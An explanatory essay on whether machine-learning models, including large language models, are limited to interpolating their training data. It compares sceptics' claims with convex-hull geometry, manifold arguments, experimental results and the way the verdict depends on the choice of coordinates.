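# Does the Difference Between Interpolation and Extrapolation Limit What Trained Models Can Do?

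## The claim that trained models only interpolate

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating a value beyond them. Machine-learning systems, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their abilities from examples. Many people think these systems can only fill the gaps between those examples, and often conclude that they cannot do anything truly new.

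In February 2024, François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, wrote that LLMs are "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and that they "work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought a fitted curve can still be very valuable for automating a known task that resembles the training data, and that memorisation is enough "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty".

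Jeremy Howard, who helped pioneer the now standard practice of training a language model on general text and then adapting it to a task, took a similar view in a podcast interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026). On whether these models can extrapolate outside the training distribution, meaning the whole spread of material that their examples came from, he said, "The answer is no, they can't." Howard works in research and development, and he reports seeing a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day when a problem takes it beyond familiar material. His mathematical explanation is that a curve fitted to points on a page shoots off in some wild direction past the last point, and that an LLM is the same thing in more dimensions. But he also concedes that the training distribution is so big, and the ways to interpolate within it so many,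 that "we don't really know yet what the limitations of that is". This concession makes it hard to argue that models are severely limited because they only interpolate.

The longest-standing version of this claim comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In 1998 he trained small neural networks on a very simple task, returning the number they were given. The training numbers were all even and written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Marcus told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that networks of this kind are "good at interpolating functions, but they're not very good at extrapolating functions". He has made the point ever since. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models built to reason at length broke down on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus read the result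 as another instance of his "training distribution argument" that networks generalise within the distribution they were exposed to and tend to break down outside it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating modern neural networks, also makes a related point in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. He says developers can pay experts to write example answers to common questions, but a long tail of questions will always be "not in your training set", and for those "you get nonsense."

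### Training, testing and points in space

Here, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes it as a function from an input x to an output y, where the parameters determine which function it is. Developers usually start with random parameters. They feed in an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this up to billions of times. The examples are the training data. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the wanted output is the next word, so the text already contains the answers. Developers usually then train the model further, on expert answers or on rewards for good answers.

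To use a formula on pictures or words, one has to turn them into numbers. Freeborn's example is a small grey image, 28 pixels by 28. Listing the brightness of each pixel turns the image into a row of 784 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 784 fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where distances and straight lines work as usual. Every possible image of that size is one point in this space, and a set of training images is a cloud of points, so "between the examples" has a geometrical meaning. Language models similarly turn each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers.

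Suppose, as a one-dimensional example, that a thermometer reads 8°C at 6 a.m., 11°C at 8, 14°C at 10 and 17°C at noon. These readings lie on a straight line that rises 1.5 degrees an hour. Using the line to estimate the temperature at 9 a.m. is interpolation, and the result, 12.5°C, is probably about right. Using it for 10 p.m. is extrapolation, and the result, 32°C, is absurd. Extrapolation doesn't always fail, and fitting a daily rise and fall to the same four readings would give a much better estimate for 10 p.m. The claim about AI seems intuitive mostly because of pictures like this one, and Howard explicitly appeals to such a picture.

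A model generalises when it gives correct output on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers check for this with a test set, which is a group of examples they hold back and do not use to adjust the parameters. A lookup table that stored every training example would score perfectly on those examples but have no output for any other input. Calling a model an interpolator therefore concedes that it generalises, at least to the gaps between its training examples.

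Sceptics can fairly reply that an ordinary test set is a weak test, because it normally comes from the same process as the training data. A high score on it is therefore little evidence of how a model will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different process. Marcus warns that success on a four-disc Tower of Hanoi can mislead people into thinking a model has a general solution when it does not. He is right that such success does not prove a general solution, whether or not the puzzle is a good test of models.

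The phrase "curve fit" is also accurate, though incomplete. Freeborn shows that a common type of network computes a surface made of flat patches joined at their edges, and that training adjusts the patches until the surface fits the data. He trained a network with only 697 parameters on 262,144 points describing a landscape with a peak and a crater, and it produced a recognisable faceted copy. This is plainly curve fitting, but the network was not storing the points, since it had only one parameter for about every 376 of them and had to pick up the shape of the landscape to fit them. How impressive a fitted surface is depends on which regularities it has captured, and calling it a curve fit does not settle that.

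### The argument in three steps

What people want from the claim is a conclusion about capability. Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. Trained models only interpolate.
2. A system that only interpolates cannot do X.
3. So trained models cannot do X.

X might be adapting to a new kind of problem, designing software unlike any that exists, or making a scientific discovery. None of the sceptics quoted above states the argument this plainly, and Howard's concession amounts to doubting its second line, because if nobody knows the limits of interpolation, nobody can yet justify a particular choice of X. Still, people are making this argument when they say "it's just interpolation" to dismiss a result or to predict that one will never come.

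The form is valid only if "interpolate" means the same thing in the first two lines. If models interpolate in one sense, and interpolating in another sense rules out X, it doesn't follow that models can't do X.

Howard's best example shows how easily the meaning of "interpolation" can shift. Anthropic had its model Claude write a compiler for the programming language C, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run. Claude wrote it in another language, Rust, with no access to any compiler's source code while it worked. Howard dismissed the result as "an interpolation between parts of the training data", since the data included many copies of existing C compilers and plenty of Rust. He adds that the new compiler repeated an unusual design choice that the creator of a well-known existing one now regards as a mistake. This is fairly good evidence of borrowing. But "interpolation"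 here means blending known things into a new combination, and the example shows that a system that interpolates in this sense can write a compiler. Interpolators were expected to fail because a fitted curve can go far wrong past the last data point. That reason applies to a different sense of the word, which depends on whether a new input lies inside the region that the data cover. Nobody has shown that a system which blends known things is confined to that region, or that it can reach only a little by blending.

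Marcus's experiment has the same ambiguity. His network trained only on even numbers, written in binary, so its training data never had a 1 in the last digit. It then failed on odd numbers such as 7, which is 111 in binary. Marcus classifies this as a failure of extrapolation, which is reasonable given the binary encoding. On the number line, however, 7 lies between 6 and 8, two numbers the network trained on, so the same test would count as interpolation.

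In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue for a similar limit, but they say that LLMs *extrapolate* from patterns absorbed in training, with the prompt selecting which patterns to use. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, having picked up from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. A system that only repeated the most likely continuation would have answered 11. Yet they conclude that such extrapolation falls short of advanced reasoning and that more training data will not extend it indefinitely. Since some writers say models are limited because they cannot extrapolate, and others because they can only extrapolate, the word "extrapolate" cannot be what supports the conclusion in both cases.

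Freeborn calls it a "folk-theory" that these systems are "generally good at interpolation but poor at extrapolation", and thinks that the quarrel over the two words stands in for a deeper one about whether models understand anything. He may well be right about the motive. The narrower question of capability can still get an answer, provided that one takes the meanings of "interpolation" singly. At least five are in use:

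- **Inside the hull.** The new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one (a condition that new inputs in spaces of a hundred or more dimensions almost never meet).
- **Along a manifold.** The new input lies between training points on a possibly curved surface of few dimensions, on or near which the data lie.
- **Exact fit.** The model matches every training example with zero error.
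- **Within the range or support.** The new input falls within the span of values in the training data, or is one that the process behind those data had some chance of producing.
- **Recombination.** The output puts known parts together in an arrangement absent from the training data.

These senses of interpolation are different ideas, rather than stronger and weaker versions of one. Exact fit concerns only how a model treats its training examples, not where a new input lies. Recombination concerns the model's output, while the hull, the manifold and the support concern its input. A model can therefore interpolate in several of these senses and extrapolate in the others on the same input.

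### What a real limit would look like

A sceptic can drop the word "interpolate" and name something that models will not do. For this to be a real limit on capability, the sceptic has to name in advance a task that no model trained in a stated way can do.

Marcus's 1998 result comes close to being a model case of a bound on what a trained network can do. A network of a stated kind was trained on even numbers in binary and then had to return odd ones. It had to fail because the standard method of training adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it. The last digit was always 0, so the connections leading from it never changed from their random starting values, and the output for that digit had been trained only to be 0. Every network trained that way on those data will have the same problem. The bound is real but very narrow, since it no longer applies once the training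 data include odd numbers. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus makes a more general diagnosis, blaming the "localism" of training for errors that multiply far from the training examples. To turn that into a bound on present-day models, someone has to specify, before seeing the results, what distance counts as far and in which coordinates to measure it.

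It matters whether a problem is labelled as inside or outside the training distribution before the model is tested, because the label is easy to apply afterwards. Howard says that when a model turns stupid, he realises "I fell outside the training data distribution". He may be right. But if failure is always taken to show that the problem was outside the distribution, and success that it was inside, then no result could count against the claim that models only interpolate, and the claim doesn't help predict what a model will do next.

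It matters just as much to state how a model was trained, and the sceptics are right to insist on this. In 2024 Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on his ARC puzzles would put LLMs on track to general intelligence. Chollet answered that it would depend on how the model reached the score, since a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. This condition is fair, though it can sound like an escape clause, because the same score means different things after different training, and a condition stated in advance is part of the bound. Marcus's complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) is fair for the same reason. OpenAI had released a large batch of new mathematical results without describing the model's architecture, its training or how often it failed, so outsiders could not tell how far the success would extend beyond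 mathematics.

Conditions added to a claim after a result deserve less credit than those stated beforehand. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He then stressed Alpöge's months of guidance and the project's dependence on Lean, a program that checks proofs. Both are relevant to what the proof implies for medicine or business, but neither would make it true that interpolating systems cannot contribute to a major new proof, if anyone was claiming that. An undefined adjective can also protect a claim from contrary results. The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that AI can never make a "genuine" scientific discovery without involvement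 with practising scientists, while allowing that computers do make new discoveries in closed domains such as games and mathematics. No experiment can test his claim until someone defines what makes a discovery genuine.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has come closer to a usable claim. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he limits his claim to models that imitate examples and do not evaluate their own output as they run. He argues that discovery requires producing variants, testing them and keeping the ones that work, and that imitation alone supplies only the variants. He exempts systems that add search, proof checking or reward, and describes several of them, including Claude Code, as "capable of true creativity and true discovery". "Real science" is still too vague to serve as the named task,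 but Sutton does specify which systems his claim covers. He separates systems by whether they test what they produce, without mentioning interpolation.

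## Interpolation as lying inside the convex hull of the training data

The most exact of the five senses is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as the case where a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data or on its boundary, and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside.

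For the thermometer readings, the hull is just the stretch of time from 6 a.m. to noon. For three points in a plane, imagine three pegs in a board with a rubber band stretched round them. The hull is the triangle that the band encloses, edges included. Put the pegs at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside, because half of the first peg plus a quarter of each of the others gives exactly (1, 1). To reach (3, 3) one needs weights of −½, ¾ and ¾, which sum to one but include a negative number, so (3, 3) is outside. (For Toby Ord, in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), such a point counts as extrapolation only if it still lies in the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains the data.)

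In any number of dimensions, a new point is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) sets up the search for these weights as a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. This avoids listing all the faces of the hull, which would be impractical in many dimensions. An equivalent test is to look for a flat cut with the new point on one side and every training point on the other. If there is one, the point is outside.

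### Why new points fall outside

In one dimension, the convex hull is the range of the data, and new points nearly always land inside it. A new point falls outside the range of N earlier ones only if it is the highest or lowest so far. If all the points come independently from the same source, the chance of that is 2/(N + 1), or about 0.2% after a thousand points. In a hundred dimensions, new points nearly always land outside the hull.

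Suppose N training points p₁, p₂, … lie in a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, and a point x lies in their convex hull, which means that x is a weighted average of them. The dot product x·pᵢ (multiply the two points coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) is larger the further pᵢ lies in the direction of x, and x·x is |x|², the square of x's distance from the origin. Since x is a weighted average of the training points, |x|² is the same weighted average of the numbers x·pᵢ. An average can't be larger than every number in it, so at least one training point satisfies x·pᵢ ≥ |x|².

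For any one pᵢ, the points x that satisfy this inequality fill the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to pᵢ. (In the plane, this is the school theorem that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle.) So N balls, one for each training point, cover the hull. Every training point is within 1 of the centre, so each ball has a radius of at most ½. Halving a ball's radius in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so each of these balls has at most 1/2ᵈ of the large ball's volume, and the hull fills at most N/2ᵈ of the large ball. A new point that is equally likely to land anywhere in the large ball therefore has at most an N/2ᵈ chance of landing in the hull.

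With a billion training points in 100 dimensions, this is 10⁹/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. For the 784 dimensions of a small grey image, it is below 10⁻²²⁰ even with a trillion training points. Choosing the training points cleverly would not help, because the argument works for any arrangement of them.

The bound is also very generous. In *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) calculated how many random training points the hull needs to fill a given share of the ball. In 100 dimensions, their formula gives roughly 10⁹³ points for an even chance that the hull contains a new point, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

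Real data do not spread evenly through a ball. The number of training points needed depends heavily on the shape of the data, though it still grows exponentially with dimension in the standard cases. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) finds that for Gaussian (bell-curve) data the number grows roughly as √(eᵈ), much more slowly than for the ball. The paper also cites an older result for training points at random corners of a cube and a new point anywhere inside it, where the number grows only as about 1.21ᵈ. In 100 dimensions that is about 240 million points, a feasible size for a training set, so 100 dimensions is not a general cutoff. In 784 dimensions it is about 10⁶⁶.

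Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, proved a result that holds for every distribution and gives perhaps the best intuition for why new points fall outside the hull. It uses α, the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through the new point can leave on one side. The number of random training points needed for an even chance of enclosing the new point is always between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α, where d is the number of dimensions.

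The centre of a symmetric cloud is easy to enclose in the convex hull of the training data, because every hyperplane through it leaves half the data on each side. In 100 dimensions, 200 training points are typically enough. But new points are hardly ever near the centre. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a typical point lies about ten standard deviations out, even though none of its coordinates is unusual, because many small departures from the average add up. Almost every new point is therefore extreme in some direction, usually one that nobody would think to name. A hyperplane through a typical point, perpendicular to the line from the centre, has only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of the data beyond it, so an even chance of enclosing the point takes more than 10²² examples.

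For text, one can skip the probabilities. A simple way to turn text into numbers gives each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate at each position, set to 1 if that word is there and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a new text were a weighted average of training texts of the same length. Wherever the new text has a 1, the average can reach 1 only if every text that carries any weight also has a 1 there. Each of those texts must then match the new one word for word. In these coordinates, a language model interpolates only on inputs that appeared verbatim in its training data, and anyone who asks a chatbot a question in their own words is making it extrapolate. (The learned lists of numbers that language models work with are different coordinates, and a change of coordinates can change the answer.)

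### Measurements on synthetic data and images

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun made this point well known in machine learning in 2021. In 2026, LeCun said that models produce "nonsense" on questions outside their training set. The two positions are compatible only because the 2026 statement was about unfamiliar questions and the 2021 one was about weighted averages.

Their simulations, with 500,000 trials, estimated how often a new point falls inside the hull as the training set grows. With Gaussian data, the training set had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep that chance constant. The same was true of data on a single winding curve, where one number is enough to specify a point's position, because the hull of a curve that bends through many dimensions also has many dimensions. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, the required training set stayed the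 same size no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space had.

This last result affects how to read the paper's main claim, that interpolation "almost surely never happens" on any dataset of more than 100 dimensions, because the dimensions that count are those of the smallest flat space containing the data. For example, a spreadsheet with 200 columns, 196 of which are fixed sums of the other four, would count as four-dimensional.

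Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images from three standard collections, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs with 150,528 numbers each). From each image they kept only a patch from the middle or a blurred and shrunken copy, and they counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more numbers per image, and was negligible well before they reached the full image. They stopped at 147 numbers, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one. They could stop there because an image whose patch falls outside the hull of the training patches must also fall outside as a whole. If the whole image were a weighted average of training images, its patch would be the same weighted average of their patches.

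One might hope that a trained network rearranges its inputs so that new ones fall between old ones. To check, the researchers passed the images through ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and took the 512 numbers that it computes for each image. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 at random and repeated the test. For comparison, they did the same with 512 random weighted sums of the pixels. The percentages of test images inside the hull were:

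| Images | Source of the numbers | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random sums of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | Random sums of pixels | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random sums of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With ten of the network's 512 numbers for each image, nearly all images lie inside the convex hull of the training data, but in the trained network nearly all are outside it once thirty are used. MNIST is a partial exception, with 14% still inside, though that figure varied a lot between runs. Adding the remaining 482 numbers can only move more images outside. Training the network had no consistent effect on the result. These figures don't address the reply that models interpolate along a curved surface in a learned space,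 because that reply uses "interpolate" in a different sense.

Their theoretical argument contains a mistake. They print a theorem, credited to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in which a new point drawn uniformly from a ball goes from almost certainly outside the hull to almost certainly inside as the number of training points passes √(2ᵈ)/d, or about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions. But by the N/2ᵈ bound, the chance that the point is inside the hull of that many training points is at most about 10⁻¹⁷, so the theorem as printed cannot be right.

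The 1988 result concerns whether all N points are corners of their own hull, with none inside the hull of the rest. This stops being true at a much smaller N than the claim that a single new point lies outside the hull, because it fails if any one of the N points is inside. Each point has a chance of at most N/2ᵈ of being inside, so the expected number of points inside is at most N²/2ᵈ, which stays below one until N reaches √(2ᵈ). The size in the printed theorem is therefore about right for whether every point is a corner, but far too small for whether a single new point is inside. The paper's conclusion still holds despite this error, because enclosing a new point takes a vastly larger training set than the printed theorem implies, making interpolation in this sense even rarer than the paper's theory suggested.

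### Outside, but not far outside

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a point just outside the hull from one far away. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured each test image's distance from the hull by finding the weighted average of training images closest to that image. Every test image in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of CIFAR, lay outside the hull.

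In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in Euclidean distance, where a unit is one step of brightness in one pixel. The hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. So even the farthest test image was closer to some blend of training images than two training images typically are to each other. The blends were also quite simple. In one example, the closest point on the hull mixed just 26 of the 50,000 training images.

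Yousefzadeh also scrambled the pixels of all the images. The test images were still outside the hull, but orders of magnitude farther from it. Real photographs evidently share a lot of structure, so new ones are close to the hull of the old ones but still outside it. He found the same pattern within a trained network. In its last layer before classification, which has only 64 dimensions, every CIFAR-10 test image was still outside the hull.

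He describes the task as extrapolation "to a moderate degree", and distinguishes it from extrapolation beyond the scope of the training set, such as asking a model that has learned to recognise shoes to find tumours in liver scans. His measurements give some support to "moderate", but the gap isn't trivial, because what had to be removed from an image to bring it into the hull tended to be related to the object pictured rather than random speckle. He also warns that distance in pixels is a rough guide to meaning, since changing the background behind a cat can move an image a long way without changing the cat.

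The picture of a fitted curve shooting off past its last data point is misleading in high dimensions. In one dimension, moving past either end of the data soon takes you far from all of it, but in thousands of dimensions a new point can be outside the hull and still have many similar examples nearby. Howard's wild curve is a reason to worry about distance from the data, and being outside the hull is very weak evidence of distance.

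### Whether being outside predicts failure

Because every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull, a model's accuracy on the test set is its accuracy outside the hull. Ordinary networks classify more than 90% of these images correctly. For MNIST, Yousefzadeh reports a simpler demonstration from his earlier work with Furong Huang. They described each image with 100 numbers, built a separate hull for each of the ten digits from the training images, and measured each test image's distance to all ten hulls. A new 7 is outside the hull of the training 7s but usually closer to it than to the hull of the 4s, and these distances alone identified more than 98.5% of the test digits.

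However, models don't automatically succeed outside the hull. Yousefzadeh trained small networks to separate two groups of points in a plane. Once a network was large enough to separate them perfectly, different training methods produced different boundaries outside the hull, even though all of them fit the data equally well. A model's behavior outside the hull therefore depends on its design and training method as well as its training examples, and those choices can make it better or worse.

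There is evidence that classifiers do somewhat worse outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues tested three common kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets, most of them from outside image recognition, and scored test points inside and outside the hull separately. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Random forests, the best of the three, scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside. Logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and support vector machines from 0.85 to 0.76. These losses justify some extra caution about points outside the hull, but they are far too small to support a claim that models work inside it and fail beyond it. Some of the loss may not be due to the hull, since points outside it also tend to have fewer training examples around them. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull but close to known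 examples could be easier to classify than one in a sparse region inside.

The strongest case for using the hull as a warning comes from chemistry. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) covers models that predict properties such as the energy needed to form a compound. Errors were low inside the hull. Most errors outside it were low too, but in every dataset except one, nearly all the large errors were outside. A chemist could sensibly use the hull to help decide which predictions to trust, but being outside it doesn't mean that a prediction is probably wrong.

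A warning that a point lies outside the hull becomes less useful as the number of dimensions rises. According to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a hull test in many dimensions classifies most points as out of distribution, so it can't separate good predictions from bad ones. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) reports this problem in models that predict how atoms interact, where almost all predictions fell outside the hull. It proposes judging reliability by the density of training points near the new point, which seems closer to what people mean when they call an input unfamiliar.

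The convex hull also cannot explain the result of Marcus's 1998 experiment, which looked like the clearest failure of extrapolation. By the argument given for text, no binary number is a weighted average of other binary numbers of the same length. The new even numbers were therefore outside the hull of the training data, just as the odd ones were, yet the network did better on the even ones.

If "interpolate" means staying inside the convex hull, the premise that trained models only interpolate is false for ordinary, successful image classifiers. It is also false for language models when their text is coded in the simple way described above. The premise that a system which only interpolates cannot do X may still be true, but it doesn't apply to these models. Nearly all the images that models classify correctly on a standard test are outside the hull, so a sceptic can't save the conclusion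 by arguing that models fail once they leave it.

Extrapolation outside the convex hull gives little support to enthusiasts either. A model extrapolates in this sense whenever it recognises a new photograph of a frog, which is no evidence that it could make a scientific discovery. Freeborn thinks both sides of the dispute are probably right, because most predictions fall outside the hull but come close to interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie.

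## Interpolation on a learned surface, and why the answer depends on the coordinates

Sceptics can fairly answer the hull argument by saying that nobody thought models worked by averaging pixels. Suppose someone films a chair while walking round it. Each frame has thousands of pixels but can be identified by one number, the camera's angle. The frames lie along a curve in the space of all possible images, and on that curve the view from 45° comes between the views from 40° and 50°. That 45° view is still outside the convex hull of the other two, because averaging their pixels produces a double exposure rather than a view of the chair from any angle.

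A curve like this is a one-dimensional manifold. A manifold can have more dimensions (the height of the camera, say, or the lighting) and it can bend, but any small enough piece of it looks flat. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that real data lie on or near such surfaces. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet makes the strong claim that "all natural data lies on a low-dimensional manifold" within the much larger space that encodes it. A grey image of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, and hardly any of these look like handwritten digits. The ones that do are connected. A slightly altered digit is usually still a digit, and one can morph any digit into any other through a series of shapes that all look at least digit-like. The statistician Rubin-Delanchy, in *The manifold hypothesis in science & AI*, calls the hypothesis widely accepted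 and also points to manifolds inside language models.

The textbook compares training to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Crumpling a two-dimensional sheet presses distant parts of it together. A network stretches and folds its input space, layer by layer, until the sheet is roughly flat. Simple blending between neighbouring examples then gives sensible answers. On this account, models interpolate along the sheet even though every new input is outside the convex hull of the training examples in pixel space.

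Chollet thinks that relying on interpolation limits what a model can do. According to the textbook, interpolation helps only with things very close to what a model has already seen, so developers should never expect "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples". He calls this ability local generalisation, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes it from two wider kinds. Local generalisation covers new inputs of a known kind, given plenty of examples of that kind. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything seen before, and he credits humans with it.

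The manifold hypothesis is the claim that data lie near a surface. A model interpolates on that surface only if the new input also lies on it, training examples surround that input, and the network has found coordinates in which "surround" has the right meaning. The hypothesis alone doesn't establish these conditions, which could hold for handwritten digits and fail for questions about law.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun had anticipated the reply. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions, whatever the dimension of the underlying manifold (Synced, 2021), and their winding curve was an example. A sceptic can accept all of that and still argue that they measured the convex hull in the wrong coordinates.

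### Looking for the surface inside a trained network

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tests the sceptics' reply most directly. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Some were plain networks with three hidden layers, and others were convolutional networks, a design suited to images. He varied their width or depth to get better and worse versions, but the last layer before the decision always had 128 units, so each network turned every image into 128 numbers.

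He then froze each classifier and trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then rebuild the original 128. The autoencoder had no access to the labels. He put the rebuilt numbers back into the classifier. If accuracy stayed the same, the compressed numbers must have kept what the classifier needed. He checked the method on artificial data whose true number of dimensions he had chosen, and accuracy recovered fully at that number.

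Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy on the real images. Better classifiers needed fewer dimensions. In spaces of two, four or eight dimensions, almost all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, so these networks were interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

Bonnasse-Gahot then tested whether being inside the hull was what mattered. In 16 dimensions, about half the test images were inside, so he could compare the two groups. He fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the classifier would get an image right from whether the image was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the better predictor. Images close to a training example were more likely to be classified correctly whether they were inside or outside, and hull membership was an unreliable guide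 once he took distance into account. The pattern held for several distance measures, except for some measures on the plain networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers anyway. He concludes that these networks generalise locally, as Chollet describes.

This is good evidence for the sceptics' account of small image classifiers, but it supports little beyond that. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment could not show what happens on a new kind of picture. The low dimension is also less surprising given that both collections have ten categories, which the last layer has to separate, and the centres of ten clusters always fit in a flat space of nine dimensions. That limit does not apply to a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, and Bonnasse-Gahot did not test one.

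Whether a test image counts as interpolation also depends on the space chosen. Nearly all the test images do in eight dimensions, but only about half do in 16, even though both spaces preserve the classifier's accuracy. It is reasonable to prefer eight dimensions for simplicity, but that is a choice between descriptions of the same classifier.

Even in eight dimensions, a point inside the hull isn't necessarily close to a training example, and Chollet's limit depends on closeness. Dividing each of the eight coordinates into just four steps gives 4⁸, or 65,536, cells. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, too few to put one in every cell. Real images cluster, so the gaps where test images fall are smaller than this suggests, but being between training points still doesn't guarantee being near one.

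A learned space can even make a mistake look like interpolation. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training data had no sofas like that, and presents this as a model breaking down on unfamiliar input. But the classifier has presumably put the sofa close to the leopards in its last layer, quite possibly inside their convex hull. If so, the model is interpolating in those coordinates, even though a person would see the sofa as a new kind of thing.

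### How a change of coordinates changes the verdict

On a circle of radius 1 with training points at 0° and 90°, the point at 45° is halfway between them if each point is described by its angle. If each point is described by its position in the plane, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their hull is the straight line that joins them, and the point at 45° is outside it, at about (0.71, 0.71). Every new point on the circle is still outside the hull however many training points are added, though with a thousand evenly spaced training points it is never outside by more than about five millionths of the radius. Bonnasse-Gahot uses a similar example with two artificial neurons to explain why test images can be outside the hull when described by 128 numbers and inside it when described by eight.

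Using the angle as the coordinate is no more neutral than using position in the plane, because the result depends on where the range of angles starts. If the training points are at 10° and 350°, the point at 0° is midway along the short arc between them, but 0 is outside the range from 10 to 350. The point at 180° is inside that range, even though it is on the far side of the circle. If angles run from −180° to 180° instead, the training points are at 10° and −10°, so 0° is inside the range and 180° is outside it.

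A model can also turn interpolation into extrapolation by computing an extra quantity. If the training inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, a new input of 2 is inside their hull. But if we describe each number x by the pair (x, x²), the training points become (1, 1) and (3, 9), and the only weighted average of them with first coordinate 2 is (2, 5). The new input is (2, 4), which is outside the hull. In these coordinates, no new number is ever inside the hull, however many training examples there are, because the average of the squares of different numbers is larger than the square of their average. The pair contains the same information as x alone, and a network may well compute something like x² in one of its layers.

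A change of coordinates can also turn extrapolation into interpolation. If the training data are at 0 and 2, the input 7 is far outside them. But if we describe each whole number by its remainder after division by 3, 7 becomes 1, which is between 0 and 2. Such changes are useful in practice too. If we have thermometer readings from 6 a.m. to noon, estimating the temperature at 9 a.m. the next day is extrapolation in hours elapsed but interpolation in time of day, and anyone making the estimate would use the time of day.

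Remainders throw information away, since 1, 4 and 7 all become 1. That is ideal for predicting a quantity that repeats every three steps, but useless for one that grows steadily. If the coordinates send every input to zero, every prediction counts as interpolation, but the predictions are useless. Smooth, reversible coordinates lose no information, but they settle which predictions are interpolations only on a line, where stretching never changes which points are between which. In a plane or any higher-dimensional space, a smooth, reversible warping can move any finite set of points to any other positions, so it can put a chosen new point either inside or outside the hull of the training data.

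The claim "this model only interpolates" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the coordinates. Some coordinates are still better than others because they put inputs with similar answers near each other, and finding them is a large part of what training is for.

### Even and odd numbers again

The experiment in Marcus (1998), *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, shows how much this matters. The network had ten input units, one for each binary digit, ten hidden units and ten output units. When Marcus trained it to return its input on all 1,024 possible patterns, it mastered them. When he trained it only on even numbers and then gave it a row of 1s, it returned the same row with a 0 at the end, in effect rounding an odd number down to an even one. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

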